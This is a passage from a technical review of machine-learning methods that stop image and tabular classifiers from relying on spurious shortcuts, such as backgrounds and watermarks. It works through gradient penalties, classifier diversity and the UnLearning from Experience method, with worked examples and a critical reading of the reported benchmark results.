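The network learned the corner rule regardless of its starting weights. The top-row rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. With a mask over the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties or fewer masks, the network used a mixture of the two rules, so a penalty that is too weak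 may leave a classifier partly dependent on the shortcut.

They also made a more realistic test, Decoy MNIST, by putting a grey 4×4-pixel square in a randomly chosen corner of each handwritten digit image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had 80. In the test images, the shade was random. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test images scored 55% on these, despite scoring 99.6% on its training images. With a gradient penalty on the region masked as the square, its accuracy on the decoy test images returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

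This result depends on an annotator who recognises the shortcut and marks it.

### Finding another explanation

*Right for the Right Reasons* also contains a version without an annotator, which its authors call "find-another-explanation". It is an early form of the two-classifier technique, and it takes the mask from a network trained beforehand:

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad \theta_i = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, A_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c[g_{\theta_i}]$$

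The first network, $\theta_0$, trains with an empty mask. The function $M_c$ then marks every pixel whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest gradient in that image. The next network trains with a penalty on its gradients at the marked pixels, its own map adds more pixels to the mask, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the inputs. They stop when accuracy falls or the maps no longer change, and leave a domain expert to decide which network is right for the best reasons.

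On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to find, so its map was noise and it did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although no one had marked the squares. In some runs the last networks began to use the squares again, which is possible because a penalty discourages the use of a feature without removing it.

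They also tried the method on a table that joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of tumours. It had only 100 examples, and four of its 34 columns described flowers. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test data and 81% on test data with the flower columns removed. In the find-another-explanation runs, the later networks relied less on the flower columns than the first network did. Their accuracy was lower on the training data but higher on the test data without those columns.

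These cases are favourable because each shortcut occupied a few inputs that were separate from the core feature. In Waterbirds, however, the background fills much of the picture. A mask covering 2% to 5% of the pixels would leave most of the water visible, and the second network might use that instead.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) ran into a similar problem in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They first trained classifiers one after another, penalising each for having input gradients like those of its predecessors. Each new classifier differed only slightly from the last. On images containing an MNIST digit, it would use another pixel of the same digit rather than a different part of the picture, even after they had trained a very large number of classifiers. To their surprise, training all the classifiers at once worked better, and they gave up the sequential version.

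### Classifiers trained together

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* had already used joint training for a different purpose. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Most methods encourage differences on the training data, where accurate classifiers have little room to differ. Ross, Pan and their colleagues wanted classifiers that agree on the training data but extrapolate differently outside it.

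Their criterion is local independence. Take an input $x$ and change it slightly in the direction that raises the output of classifier $g$ the most. Classifier $f$ is locally independent of $g$ if its own output stays the same. For a very small step of size $\epsilon$, that direction is the input gradient of $g$, and the change in $f$ is approximately

$$f(x + \epsilon\nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

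The change is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. If the picture shows a waterbird on a lake and $g$ relies on the lake, making the water bluer raises the output of $g$ without changing the output of $f$.

The raw product of two gradients also depends on their lengths. Ross and colleagues therefore divide by the lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and square the result. For a set of classifiers with parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the loss is

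$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\theta_m) + \lambda\sum_{\ell\neq m}\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\big(\nabla f(x;\theta_m),\,\nabla f(x;\theta_\ell)\big)\right]$$

The squared cosine is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. Adding a little random noise to the input changes the outputs of both classifiers, and the cosine is the correlation between the two changes.

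They tested the method on five standard tabular datasets, training on the half of the examples closest to the average and testing on the half furthest from it. They scored each ensemble by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On radar measurements of the ionosphere, the method's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for an ensemble of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On the mushroom dataset it was 0.96 compared with 0.92, and on the other three datasets the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples but made no difference with over a million, probably because fewer rules fit so much data.

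The intensive-care networks also gave a practical example of features that carry the same information. High blood creatinine indicates organ trouble, yet ordinary networks associated it with slightly better survival, which confused the clinicians. Those networks relied instead on blood urea and urine output, which indicate the same trouble. In a set trained with the penalty, one network used creatinine and associated high levels with death, as expected.

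Images pose a difficulty that these tables do not, because a picture has thousands of pixels but real photographs vary in far fewer ways. Two classifiers can make the same decision on every real picture and still have gradients at right angles, because they respond differently to pixel patterns that never occur in a photograph. Ross and colleagues suggest comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along directions in which the data vary, or applying the penalty to features from another network instead of pixels.

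### The collage experiment

Teney and colleagues took up the second option for photographs. All their classifiers $g_1, g_2, \dots$ can share one large network that turns an image into features $h$, and each classifier is a small network on top. They measure the similarity of two classifiers by the plain dot product of their gradients, and add it up over all pairs and all training images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(g_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla_h g_i^\star(h^k)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h^k)$$

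The star means that they use the gradient of each classifier's highest score. Unlike the squared cosine, this penalty keeps falling as the angle between two gradients grows past 90 degrees. Mitchell and colleagues' opposite-map loss takes this property further. Teney and colleagues also tried cosines and several more elaborate measures, but none worked better than the dot product.

Their main test used image collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Each block showed one of two classes, and in training all four blocks agreed with the label. In each of the four test sets, one block still agreed with the label and the other three were random, so accuracy on each set shows how well a classifier can use that block. The networks worked directly on the pixels.

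For a collection of classifiers, the table gives the highest accuracy any of them reached on each test set. The top row is an upper limit from networks trained with only one informative block.

| Classifiers | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one informative block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8, with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
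| 32, with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96, with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 classifiers used only the digit, so different starting weights alone produced no variety. With the penalty, every collection contained classifiers that used the other blocks, and each classifier usually did well on only one test set. The CIFAR-10 block was the hardest and required many classifiers. With 8, the best accuracy on it was less than 6 points above chance, and even with 96 it was 7 points below the limit.

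If the CIFAR-10 photograph were the core feature, a method with only two classifiers would probably fail here. The first would use the digit, and the penalty would not stop the second from using the house number or the clothing.

### Which classifier to keep

The collage figures apply only if somebody picks the right classifier from the collection. Accuracy on ordinary validation images can't identify it, since all four blocks predict the label there. Teney and colleagues accept that the training data do not determine which feature is core. In their view, the advantage of a collection is that this information isn't needed until after training. A developer could then choose a classifier by testing the collection on a small set of labelled images in which the features conflict, or by looking at the input gradients. On the collages, each classifier's gradients were concentrated in particular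 blocks, so a person who knew which block mattered could choose from the gradient maps.

The choice of classifier mattered less on photographs, where the collections were less varied. The Biased Activity Recognition dataset shows six activities against typical backgrounds in training, such as climbing on rock, and different ones in testing, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 independent classifiers scored 64.9%, and the best of 64 trained with the alignment penalty scored 67.1%. A classifier picked at random from the penalized collection would score 64.4% on average, below the best independent one.

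This small gain does not clearly come from making the classifiers differ, because a penalty that only kept each classifier's own gradients small reached 67.0%, practically the same. A transfer test gave better evidence for diversity. Teney and colleagues chose the classifier that did best on one collection of pictures and used it to detect horses and people in another. Its AUC was 79.7% when the classifiers were trained to differ, compared with 74.6% when they were trained independently and 74.1% with the penalty on gradient size.

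The number of classifiers is hard to choose. One classifier may mix core and spurious features if there are too few, while several may each learn a fragment of the core feature if there are too many, so that none is good alone. Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that a collection of any size will contain the classifier a developer wants.

Averaging the classifiers' outputs, as in an ordinary ensemble, avoids having to choose one classifier, but it lets classifiers that rely on shortcuts affect the prediction. The two-classifier technique avoids the choice by always keeping the second classifier. This is much simpler, but the second classifier is the right choice only if it has switched to relying on the core feature.

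Other methods make classifiers differ in their outputs instead of their gradients. This avoids second derivatives but requires extra images, because accurate classifiers must agree on the training set. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents D-BAT, which trains classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on images from a different distribution. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, which uses unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, plus labels for a few of them. Images of waterbirds on land would work well, since a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background must disagree about them. The method can fail if the extra images are easy to tell from the training images, because a classifier can then learn to recognise where an image came from and disagree only on the extra ones, without learning any new feature of the birds.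 *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges this additional shortcut.

### When the next classifier uses another shortcut

Researchers had tested most remedies on datasets with a single known shortcut, such as Waterbirds. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that such tests miss a common failure, in which a method reduces a model's reliance on one shortcut but increases its reliance on another.

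Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure reliance on two spurious cues, the background and the object beside the car. Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Worst-group accuracy usually reflects the group where neither matches, so it can miss changes in the other groups. Li and colleagues instead report three gaps, which measure how far accuracy drops from images mixed in the training proportions to images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both.

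Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers already knew that classifiers use background and texture as shortcuts there. Li and colleagues found another shortcut, a watermark in Chinese characters that appears on many training pictures of cartons. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop over all the models they tested was 10.7 points. Even CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

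One of the networks had been trained on pictures with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, 12 more than for the ordinary network. That fits the Whac-A-Mole pattern, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. But the same network lost only 17.3 points of overall accuracy when the watermark appeared, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, so its reliance on watermarks had not clearly increased. The effects of two shortcuts also don't always add up. *MiMu* (2025), a study of image and text classifiers, reports that a model's performance with two shortcuts often lies between its performance with each one alone.

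A gap can widen even if the classifier relies on the second shortcut no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows why with a linear model in which each feature has a fixed weight. A feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ in training has a weight of $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. This weight counts for the correct class if the feature matches the label in a given image and against it otherwise, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. For UrbanCars, the background and the object each have a weight of $\log 19$, or about 2.9. If the car's shape matches the label 90% of the time, an invented figure, its weight is about 2.2. The table gives the total for images in which the car's shape is typical of its class.

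| Background | Object | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Unusual | Usual | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Usual | Unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Unusual | Unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Removing the background changes the third row from right to wrong. The object's vote is still 2.9, but the usual background no longer offsets it. The lowest total also rises, from −3.7 to −0.7, and Alavi proves that in this model, removing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. A method can therefore improve or maintain its worst-group accuracy while misclassifying images it used to classify correctly.

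Alavi measured the same pattern in a ResNet-50, on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. He removed a shortcut by randomising it in the training images. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with only an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised. The losses were much larger in networks trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with eight artificial shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four conflicted with the label.

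Neither these experiments, which changed the images, nor the methods that Li and colleagues compared used a gradient penalty. The risk is probably at least as great for a penalty based on a first classifier's map, because the map mostly shows the shortcut that classifier uses, and the second classifier still has to fit the training labels with whatever remains. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the usual tests would not reveal the problem, because they check only whether a classifier avoids a known shortcut, not what it uses instead.

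Repeating the procedure, as in find-another-explanation, removes more shortcuts but eventually removes the core feature as well. Alavi's own method, PEEL, adds a check to prevent this. In each round, it tries edits to the images, such as a new background, and finds those that change the classifier's output most. A reviewer then inspects a sample of the edited images and rejects any edit that changes the true label. The classifier trains again on images with the remaining edits, and the rounds end when no edit has more effect than a harmless one. On the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, the first round identified the background, the watermark and an edit that replaced the bird itself. The reviewer rejected the bird replacement, and worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the check.

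That result relied on exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. When generative models proposed and made the edits, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, still above the 66.5% from ordinary training. These edits rarely damaged the bird, but many left the background largely unchanged.

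## UnLearning from Experience: training towards the opposite map

UnLearning from Experience needs only two classifiers and no annotated masks. Mitchell and colleagues train both at the same time on the same labels, and add an explanation loss to the second classifier that is lowest when its saliency map is the exact opposite of the first one's. Teney and colleagues' dot-product penalty already favoured gradients that point in opposite directions, but UnLearning from Experience makes the opposite direction the explicit target.

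The first classifier $s$ trains with ordinary cross-entropy and no other constraint. The second classifier $t$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\hat{y}_t, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|N(-g_s) - N(g_t)\big\|_2^2, \qquad N(z) = \frac{z}{\max|z|}$$

where $g_s = \partial s/\partial x$ and $g_t = \partial t/\partial x$ are the two input gradients. The function $N$ divides a map by its largest absolute value, so that a classifier cannot lower the loss just by shrinking all its gradients. Mitchell and colleagues scale the two terms to the same order of magnitude, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, then sets the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ the map has no influence, and at $\lambda = 0$ the second classifier ignores the labels.

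One training step runs as follows:

1. Give the same batch of images to both classifiers.
2. Compute the first classifier's cross-entropy and its gradients $g_s$.
3. Compute the second classifier's cross-entropy and its gradients $g_t$.
4. Reverse the sign of $g_s$, normalise both maps, and add up the squared differences.
5. Update the first classifier using its cross-entropy alone, and the second using the combined loss.

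The last step has to treat $g_s$ as a fixed target. Otherwise, training could also reduce the difference by changing the first classifier's gradients, and that classifier would no longer be unconstrained.

Mitchell and colleagues expect that the better the first classifier learns the shortcut, the more robust the second will become. They also expect noise in the saliency maps to average out over many batches.

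### An opposite map is not an indifferent one

The formula doesn't match Mitchell and colleagues' explanation that the second classifier should give low importance to the areas that matter most to the first, and vice versa. Gradients have signs, so where the first classifier's normalised gradient is 1, the target for the second is −1, which makes that area equally important but reverses its effect on the output. Where the first classifier's gradient is 0, the target is also 0, so the loss discourages the second classifier from using anything the first one ignored.

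This example uses invented numbers, not ones from Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose the input has one core feature and one shortcut, and the first classifier's gradient is 0.2 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut. The target for the second classifier is then (−0.2, −1). The table compares the opposite-map loss with two other penalties, the squared cosine between the two classifiers' gradients and the squared gradient on the shortcut alone.

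| Second classifier | Gradient (core, shortcut) | Opposite-map loss | Squared cosine | Squared shortcut gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | (0.2, 1) | 4.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Core feature only | (1, 0) | 2.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Core feature, shortcut in reverse | (1, −1) | 1.44 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Exact opposite of the first | (−0.2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The opposite-map loss is $(-0.2-1)^2 + (-1-0)^2 = 2.44$ for the classifier that uses only the core feature. The loss falls to 1.44 if that classifier also counts the shortcut as evidence against the usual label, which in Waterbirds would mean treating a lake as a reason to answer "landbird". The other two penalties are lowest for the classifier that uses only the bird, out of the four in the table. Of the two, only the squared cosine works without a mask.

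The opposite-map loss also doesn't reward using the core feature, the bird's shape. Its target for that feature is −0.2, so the second classifier would do best on this loss by using the shape slightly in reverse. Only the cross-entropy term rewards using the shape correctly, so the full loss still needs the labels.

Cross-entropy also limits how far the shortcut can be reversed, since most training images have the usual background. Suppose the bird and background features are each +1 if they point to the correct label and −1 otherwise, and the classifier's score is their sum weighted by its gradients. With weights of 1 for the bird and −1 for the background, a waterbird on water scores 0, so the classifier can only guess. With weights of 1 and −0.8, it scores 0.2 on water and 1.8 on land. Both answers are right, and multiplying both weights by ten makes them confident without changing the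 normalised map. The opposite-map loss is 1.48, still well below the 2.44 for ignoring the background. But the usual combination now has the smaller margin, so an indistinct bird is more likely to cause a mistake on the usual background than on the unusual one.

A developer therefore has to set $\lambda$ so that the map loss pushes the classifier away from the shortcut about as strongly as the labels pull it towards the shortcut. Choosing the value with the best worst-group accuracy does this, because a classifier pushed too far in either direction does badly on some group.

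### Training only the last layer

The formula uses gradients with respect to pixels, but Mitchell and colleagues' main results on photographs come from a simpler version. They start from pretrained networks, freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer for 300 epochs. Earlier studies had found that changing only the last layer can make a network more robust. Mitchell and colleagues add that features which overlap in the pixels may be separate in the last layer.

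The frozen layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. The last layer then computes a score, or logit, for each class $c$:

$$z_c = w_c^{\top}h(x) + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h} = w_c$$

The gradient does not contain $x$. If the saliency map is the gradient of a logit, it is simply the weight vector for that class and is the same for every image in the dataset. The explanation loss becomes

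$$\big\|N(-w_c^{\,s}) - N(w_c^{\,t})\big\|_2^2$$

where $w_c^{\,s}$ and $w_c^{\,t}$ are the weights of the two classifiers. In this version, the method trains two linear classifiers on the same features and pulls the weights of one towards the negative of the other's. It needs no second derivatives, since the gradient in the loss is already a weight.

For the ResNets, Mitchell and colleagues take the gradients at the output of the last convolutional block, before the network averages each activation map into a single feature. The resulting saliency map has spatial positions, but the gradient for a given activation map is the same at all of them. On a seven-by-seven grid, the gradient of the logit with respect to activation map $k$ is $w_{ck}/49$ in every cell, and dividing by the largest value removes the 49. The saliency map therefore ranks features, such as a filter for rippled water, but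 cannot show where in the picture the water is.

That is a disadvantage if the developer wants to see what the first classifier relied on, but it may help with CelebA. Unlike a map of locations, a weight vector can separate hair colour from signs of gender if the pretrained network represents them with different features.

The calculation changes if the method differentiates probabilities instead of logits. Mitchell and colleagues define $s(x)$ as the most probable class, and a class number has no useful derivative, so an implementation has to use some underlying score. Their main text does not specify which. For the softmax probability $p_c$, the gradient is

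$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h} = p_c\Big(w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

With two classes this equals $p_1(1-p_1)(w_1 - w_2)$ for the first class. The direction is still the same for every image, but the length varies from 0.25 times the weight difference at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 times at 0.99. $N$ removes this variation if it normalizes each image separately, but if it divides a whole batch by one number, uncertain images have more influence than confident ones.

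With more than two classes, the direction varies as well. In Spawrious, if the classifier splits its probability mostly between corgi and bulldog, the map for "corgi" is roughly the difference between the weights for those two breeds. If the second breed is Labrador, its weights replace the bulldog's. The maps therefore differ between images, but they are all combinations of the same four weight vectors.

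It also matters which class each map explains. Suppose each map explains its own classifier's most probable class, as the definition of $s(x)$ suggests. For an image of a waterbird on land, the first classifier predicts "landbird" and the second predicts "waterbird". With two softmax classes, the gradients for these predictions already have opposite signs, so reversing one of them makes the loss lowest when the second classifier has the same weights as the first. This would affect only images on which the two disagree, which are a small part of the training set but include the exceptions that matter most. Differentiating the correct label's score in both classifiers would avoid the problem.

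### Two different architectures

The loss compares maps entry by entry, so it requires layers of the same size, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer and a ResNet-50 has 2,048. To pair such networks, Mitchell and colleagues compare how each network relates the images in a batch to one another.

Let $A$ be a network's activations at some layer for a batch of $b$ images, with one row per image and $d$ columns. The product

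$$E = AA^{\top}$$

has $b$ rows and $b$ columns whatever the value of $d$. The entry in row $m$ and column $n$ is the dot product of the activations for images $m$ and $n$, a measure of their similarity. The loss then compares $-E_s$ from the first classifier with $E_t$ from the second, in the same form as before.

In an invented example, the first classifier treats two images of birds on water as similar, with activations of length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. The four entries of the target are then −1, −0.8, −0.8 and −1. If the second classifier's activations also have length 1, its loss is 13.12 when their dot product is 0.8, 9.28 when it is 0, and 8 when it is −0.8. The loss therefore discourages the second classifier from grouping images the way the first one does. It cannot reach zero, because the target's diagonal entries are negative and the second classifier's are squared lengths,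 which are never negative.

This variant uses no gradient, so its signal is not a saliency map. It also gives a different result from the main loss for a classifier that is wrong about everything. Reversing the sign of all activations leaves $AA^{\top}$ unchanged, so a complete reversal of the first classifier has the same loss as a copy of it.

Mitchell and colleagues tried every pairing of three networks on Waterbirds: the two ResNets and ViT-H-14, a much larger vision transformer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

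| Second classifier | First: ResNet-18 | First: ResNet-50 | First: ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.7% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| ViT-H-14 | 91.7% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

Changing the first classifier moved the result by at most 1.9 points, while changing the second moved it by 4 to 6. The table does not quite support Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy rises consistently with the total complexity of the pair, because a ResNet-50 as the second classifier did worse when the first was the transformer than when it was either ResNet. The capacity of the second classifier, which they also identify as the main factor, explains the results better.

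The first classifier had a small effect, perhaps because all three networks learned the same shortcut and so provided the same signal, or perhaps because the signal matters less than the second classifier's pretrained features. The pairings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Results on digits

The MNIST experiments are the clearest test of the method with pixel gradients. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two linear layers from scratch, once with ERM and once with their method. They used ordinary MNIST, MNIST with the label encoded in the upper left corner, and a ten-colour version of Coloured MNIST in which each digit always had its own colour.

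| Training images | Test images | ERM | UnLearning from Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner code | Corner code | 100% | 95% |
| Corner code | Ordinary MNIST | 85% | 95% |
| Coloured | Coloured | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured | Ordinary MNIST | 21% | 40% |
| Ordinary MNIST | Ordinary MNIST | 99% | 97% |

The result for the corner code is impressive because error-based methods have no errors to learn from when the spurious correlation is perfect. The second classifier scored 95% whether or not the code was present, which suggests that it made almost no use of the code, rather than using it in reverse. Its input gradients were also concentrated on the digits and no longer on the corner. Images with deliberately wrong codes would have been a stricter test, since a missing code doesn't point the classifier to a wrong digit.

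On Coloured MNIST, accuracy without the colours almost doubled, but only to 40%. The second classifier made no mistakes when the colours were present, so it clearly still relied on them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can help "to an extent" when two features occupy the same pixels, which is fair.

The method lowered accuracy from 100% to 95% on images with the code, a larger drop than the two points on ordinary MNIST.

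### Results on photographs

For the photographs, Mitchell and colleagues compare their last-layer version with results from other papers. All figures below are worst-group accuracies with a ResNet-50. The table includes methods described earlier as well as Spread Spurious Attribute, which learns to predict the spurious feature from a few labelled examples and uses its predictions as group labels.

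| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 70.6% | 34.0% |
| Environment inference | 78.7% | 83.3% | 50.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 55.8% |
| UnLearning from Experience | 89.0% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 86.0% | 88.3% | 75.2% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 89.8% | not given |
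| SPARE | not given | not given | 76.9% |

The method far outperforms ERM on every dataset and also outperforms the other methods that train a pair of classifiers, *Learning from Failure* and Just Train Twice. Mitchell and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on Waterbirds and CelebA. With a ResNet-50, the method ties for first place on Waterbirds and comes third on CelebA, behind two methods that use group labels in training. The larger transformer raised worst-group accuracy to 93.6% on Waterbirds and 87.1% on CelebA.

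The Waterbirds result is also some evidence against strong reverse use of the background. The unweighted mean accuracy over the four groups was 89.6% and the lowest group was at 89.0%, so no group can have been above $4 \times 89.6 - 3 \times 89.0 = 91.4\%$. A classifier that used the background strongly in either direction would have had a wider spread between groups. On this dataset, the trained classifier seems to have made little use of the background, as one would expect if $\lambda$ was chosen by worst-group accuracy.

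By the same bound, the second classifier's average accuracy was at most 91.4% whatever the proportions of the groups, whereas the ERM classifier scored 97.3% on pictures in the training proportions. The ERM classifier would therefore make fewer mistakes in a setting where waterbirds appear mostly on water.

Mitchell and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps for random Waterbirds test images. The ERM classifier's maps mostly highlighted the background, and the second classifier's mostly highlighted the bird. This agrees with the accuracies but is weaker evidence that the second classifier ignores the background, because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. A classifier that counts water as evidence against "waterbird" could have the same blank background in its map as one that ignores water.

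UrbanCars is harder because it has two shortcuts, the background and an object. Li and colleagues gave it 4,000 training images per label, so with their proportions only about 20 of the 8,000 images have both an unusual background and an unusual object. UnLearning from Experience raised worst-group accuracy to 71.6%, 43.2 points above ERM, and had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, 98.2%. That average presumably weights groups by their share of the training data, as Li and colleagues do, because an unweighted mean over eight groups with one at 71.6% could not exceed 96.5%. The gap of more than 26 points between the average and the worst group suggests that the second classifier still relied on at least one shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues do not report the separate background and object gaps that Li and colleagues use, so it is unclear which.

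### Mixed results on Spawrious

Results on Spawrious are more uneven. The comparison with other methods uses average accuracy because the dataset's creators reported only that. Among those methods, Just Train Twice does best on the harder one-to-one tasks, and Mixup-RS, which trains on blends of images, has the best overall average.

| Task | ERM | Just Train Twice | Mixup-RS | UnLearning from Experience |
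|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 87.3% | 82.8% | 75.4% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 87.4% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 60.6% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 57.6% | 71.2% | 80.4% |

UnLearning from Experience had the highest accuracy on all three many-to-many tasks, leading by more than 7 points on the hard one. On the medium one-to-one task, it scored below ordinary training (ERM) and about 12 points below Just Train Twice, so Mitchell and colleagues are generous in calling their one-to-one results competitive. They do not explain the weaker result. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a better pretrained network, ViT-H-14, raised worst-group accuracy on that task from 54.5% to 89.3%.

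They also report worst-group accuracies for ERM and their method with the same ResNet-18. Averaged over the three difficulties, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 65.7% on the one-to-one tasks and from 62.5% to 69.8% on the many-to-many tasks. These gains of about 15 and 7 points are probably a better guide to its effect than the gains of 29 to 44 points on the other datasets, where the ERM figures come from other papers.

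In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, published in *Pattern Analysis and Applications*, Mitchell and colleagues claim worst-group gains of up to 29.0 points on Waterbirds, 44.2 on CelebA, 29.4 on Spawrious and 43.2 on UrbanCars. The Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars figures match the worst-group differences in the 2024 version. The Spawrious figure matches a difference in average accuracy, between 53.05% and 82.43% on the medium many-to-many task, so they may have mixed two measures. The largest worst-group gain in the ResNet-18 comparison was 16.8 points.

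### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Mitchell and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds three times for each of several values of $\lambda$ and report that the method does well over a wide range of values. They also replaced the squared differences in the map loss with absolute differences, which lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.0% to 87.3% and average accuracy from 89.6% to 89.0%. The choice of distance measure between the maps therefore seems to matter little.

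However, both measures have the same target, so comparing them does not test the choice of an opposite map. A comparison with the squared cosine would test it, because the squared cosine is low for a classifier that ignores the shortcut and higher for one that strongly reverses it.

It is also hard to tell how much of a 1.7-point difference is noise. Mitchell and colleagues report the main Waterbirds result as 89.0% ± 0.02 over five runs, and the 0.02 could be a percentage or a fraction. A percentage would make the results remarkably stable. A fraction is more plausible, because their table for networks trained from scratch has deviations of about 1 point. In that case, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, and several of the differences between architectures are too small to interpret.

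### The need for group labels

According to the journal abstract, the method works "without requiring group labels". The training loss uses only images and class labels, but the experiments also require group labels on the validation set to choose hyperparameters. For each dataset and network, Mitchell and colleagues try 110 combinations of 11 values of $\lambda$, five learning rates (powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.00001) and two regularisation strengths. They keep the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

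They acknowledge this when discussing related work and describe it as normal practice among rival methods. But in the CelebA comparison, they write that their method, unlike the others, uses no group labels in training or validation. Their tables also mark *Learning from Failure*, environment inference and Just Train Twice as using group labels and leave their own method unmarked, although all four need the labels only to choose settings.

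The labels probably matter a lot, as they did for Just Train Twice. Mitchell and colleagues do not report results with settings chosen by average accuracy instead. Their method could be less affected, because a wide range of values of $\lambda$ work. But average accuracy on a validation set with the usual proportions would favour $\lambda$ near 1, where the second classifier can use the background.

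EVaLS, a method from *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, chooses settings without group labels. It uses a classifier trained with ERM to divide the validation images into artificial environments in which the spurious correlation differs, then chooses settings by accuracy in the worst environment. This might also work for UnLearning from Experience, although it adds another step that depends on the ERM classifier having learned the spurious feature.

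### How much the map contributes

The 29-point gain on Waterbirds comes from comparing two experiments that differ in more than the map. For their 2019 ERM baseline, Sagawa and colleagues trained the whole ResNet-50. Mitchell and colleagues trained only the last layer, started from the newer ImageNet1K_V2 weights, and searched for the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. Each of these differences could affect the result even if the map had no influence.

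The transformer offers a closer comparison. A method that Mitchell and colleagues call EE trains an ordinary linear layer on features from a ViT-H-14 and reaches 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Their own method reaches 93.6% with the same architecture. The map may account for some of the 3.5-point difference, but good pretrained features are enough to achieve most of that accuracy.

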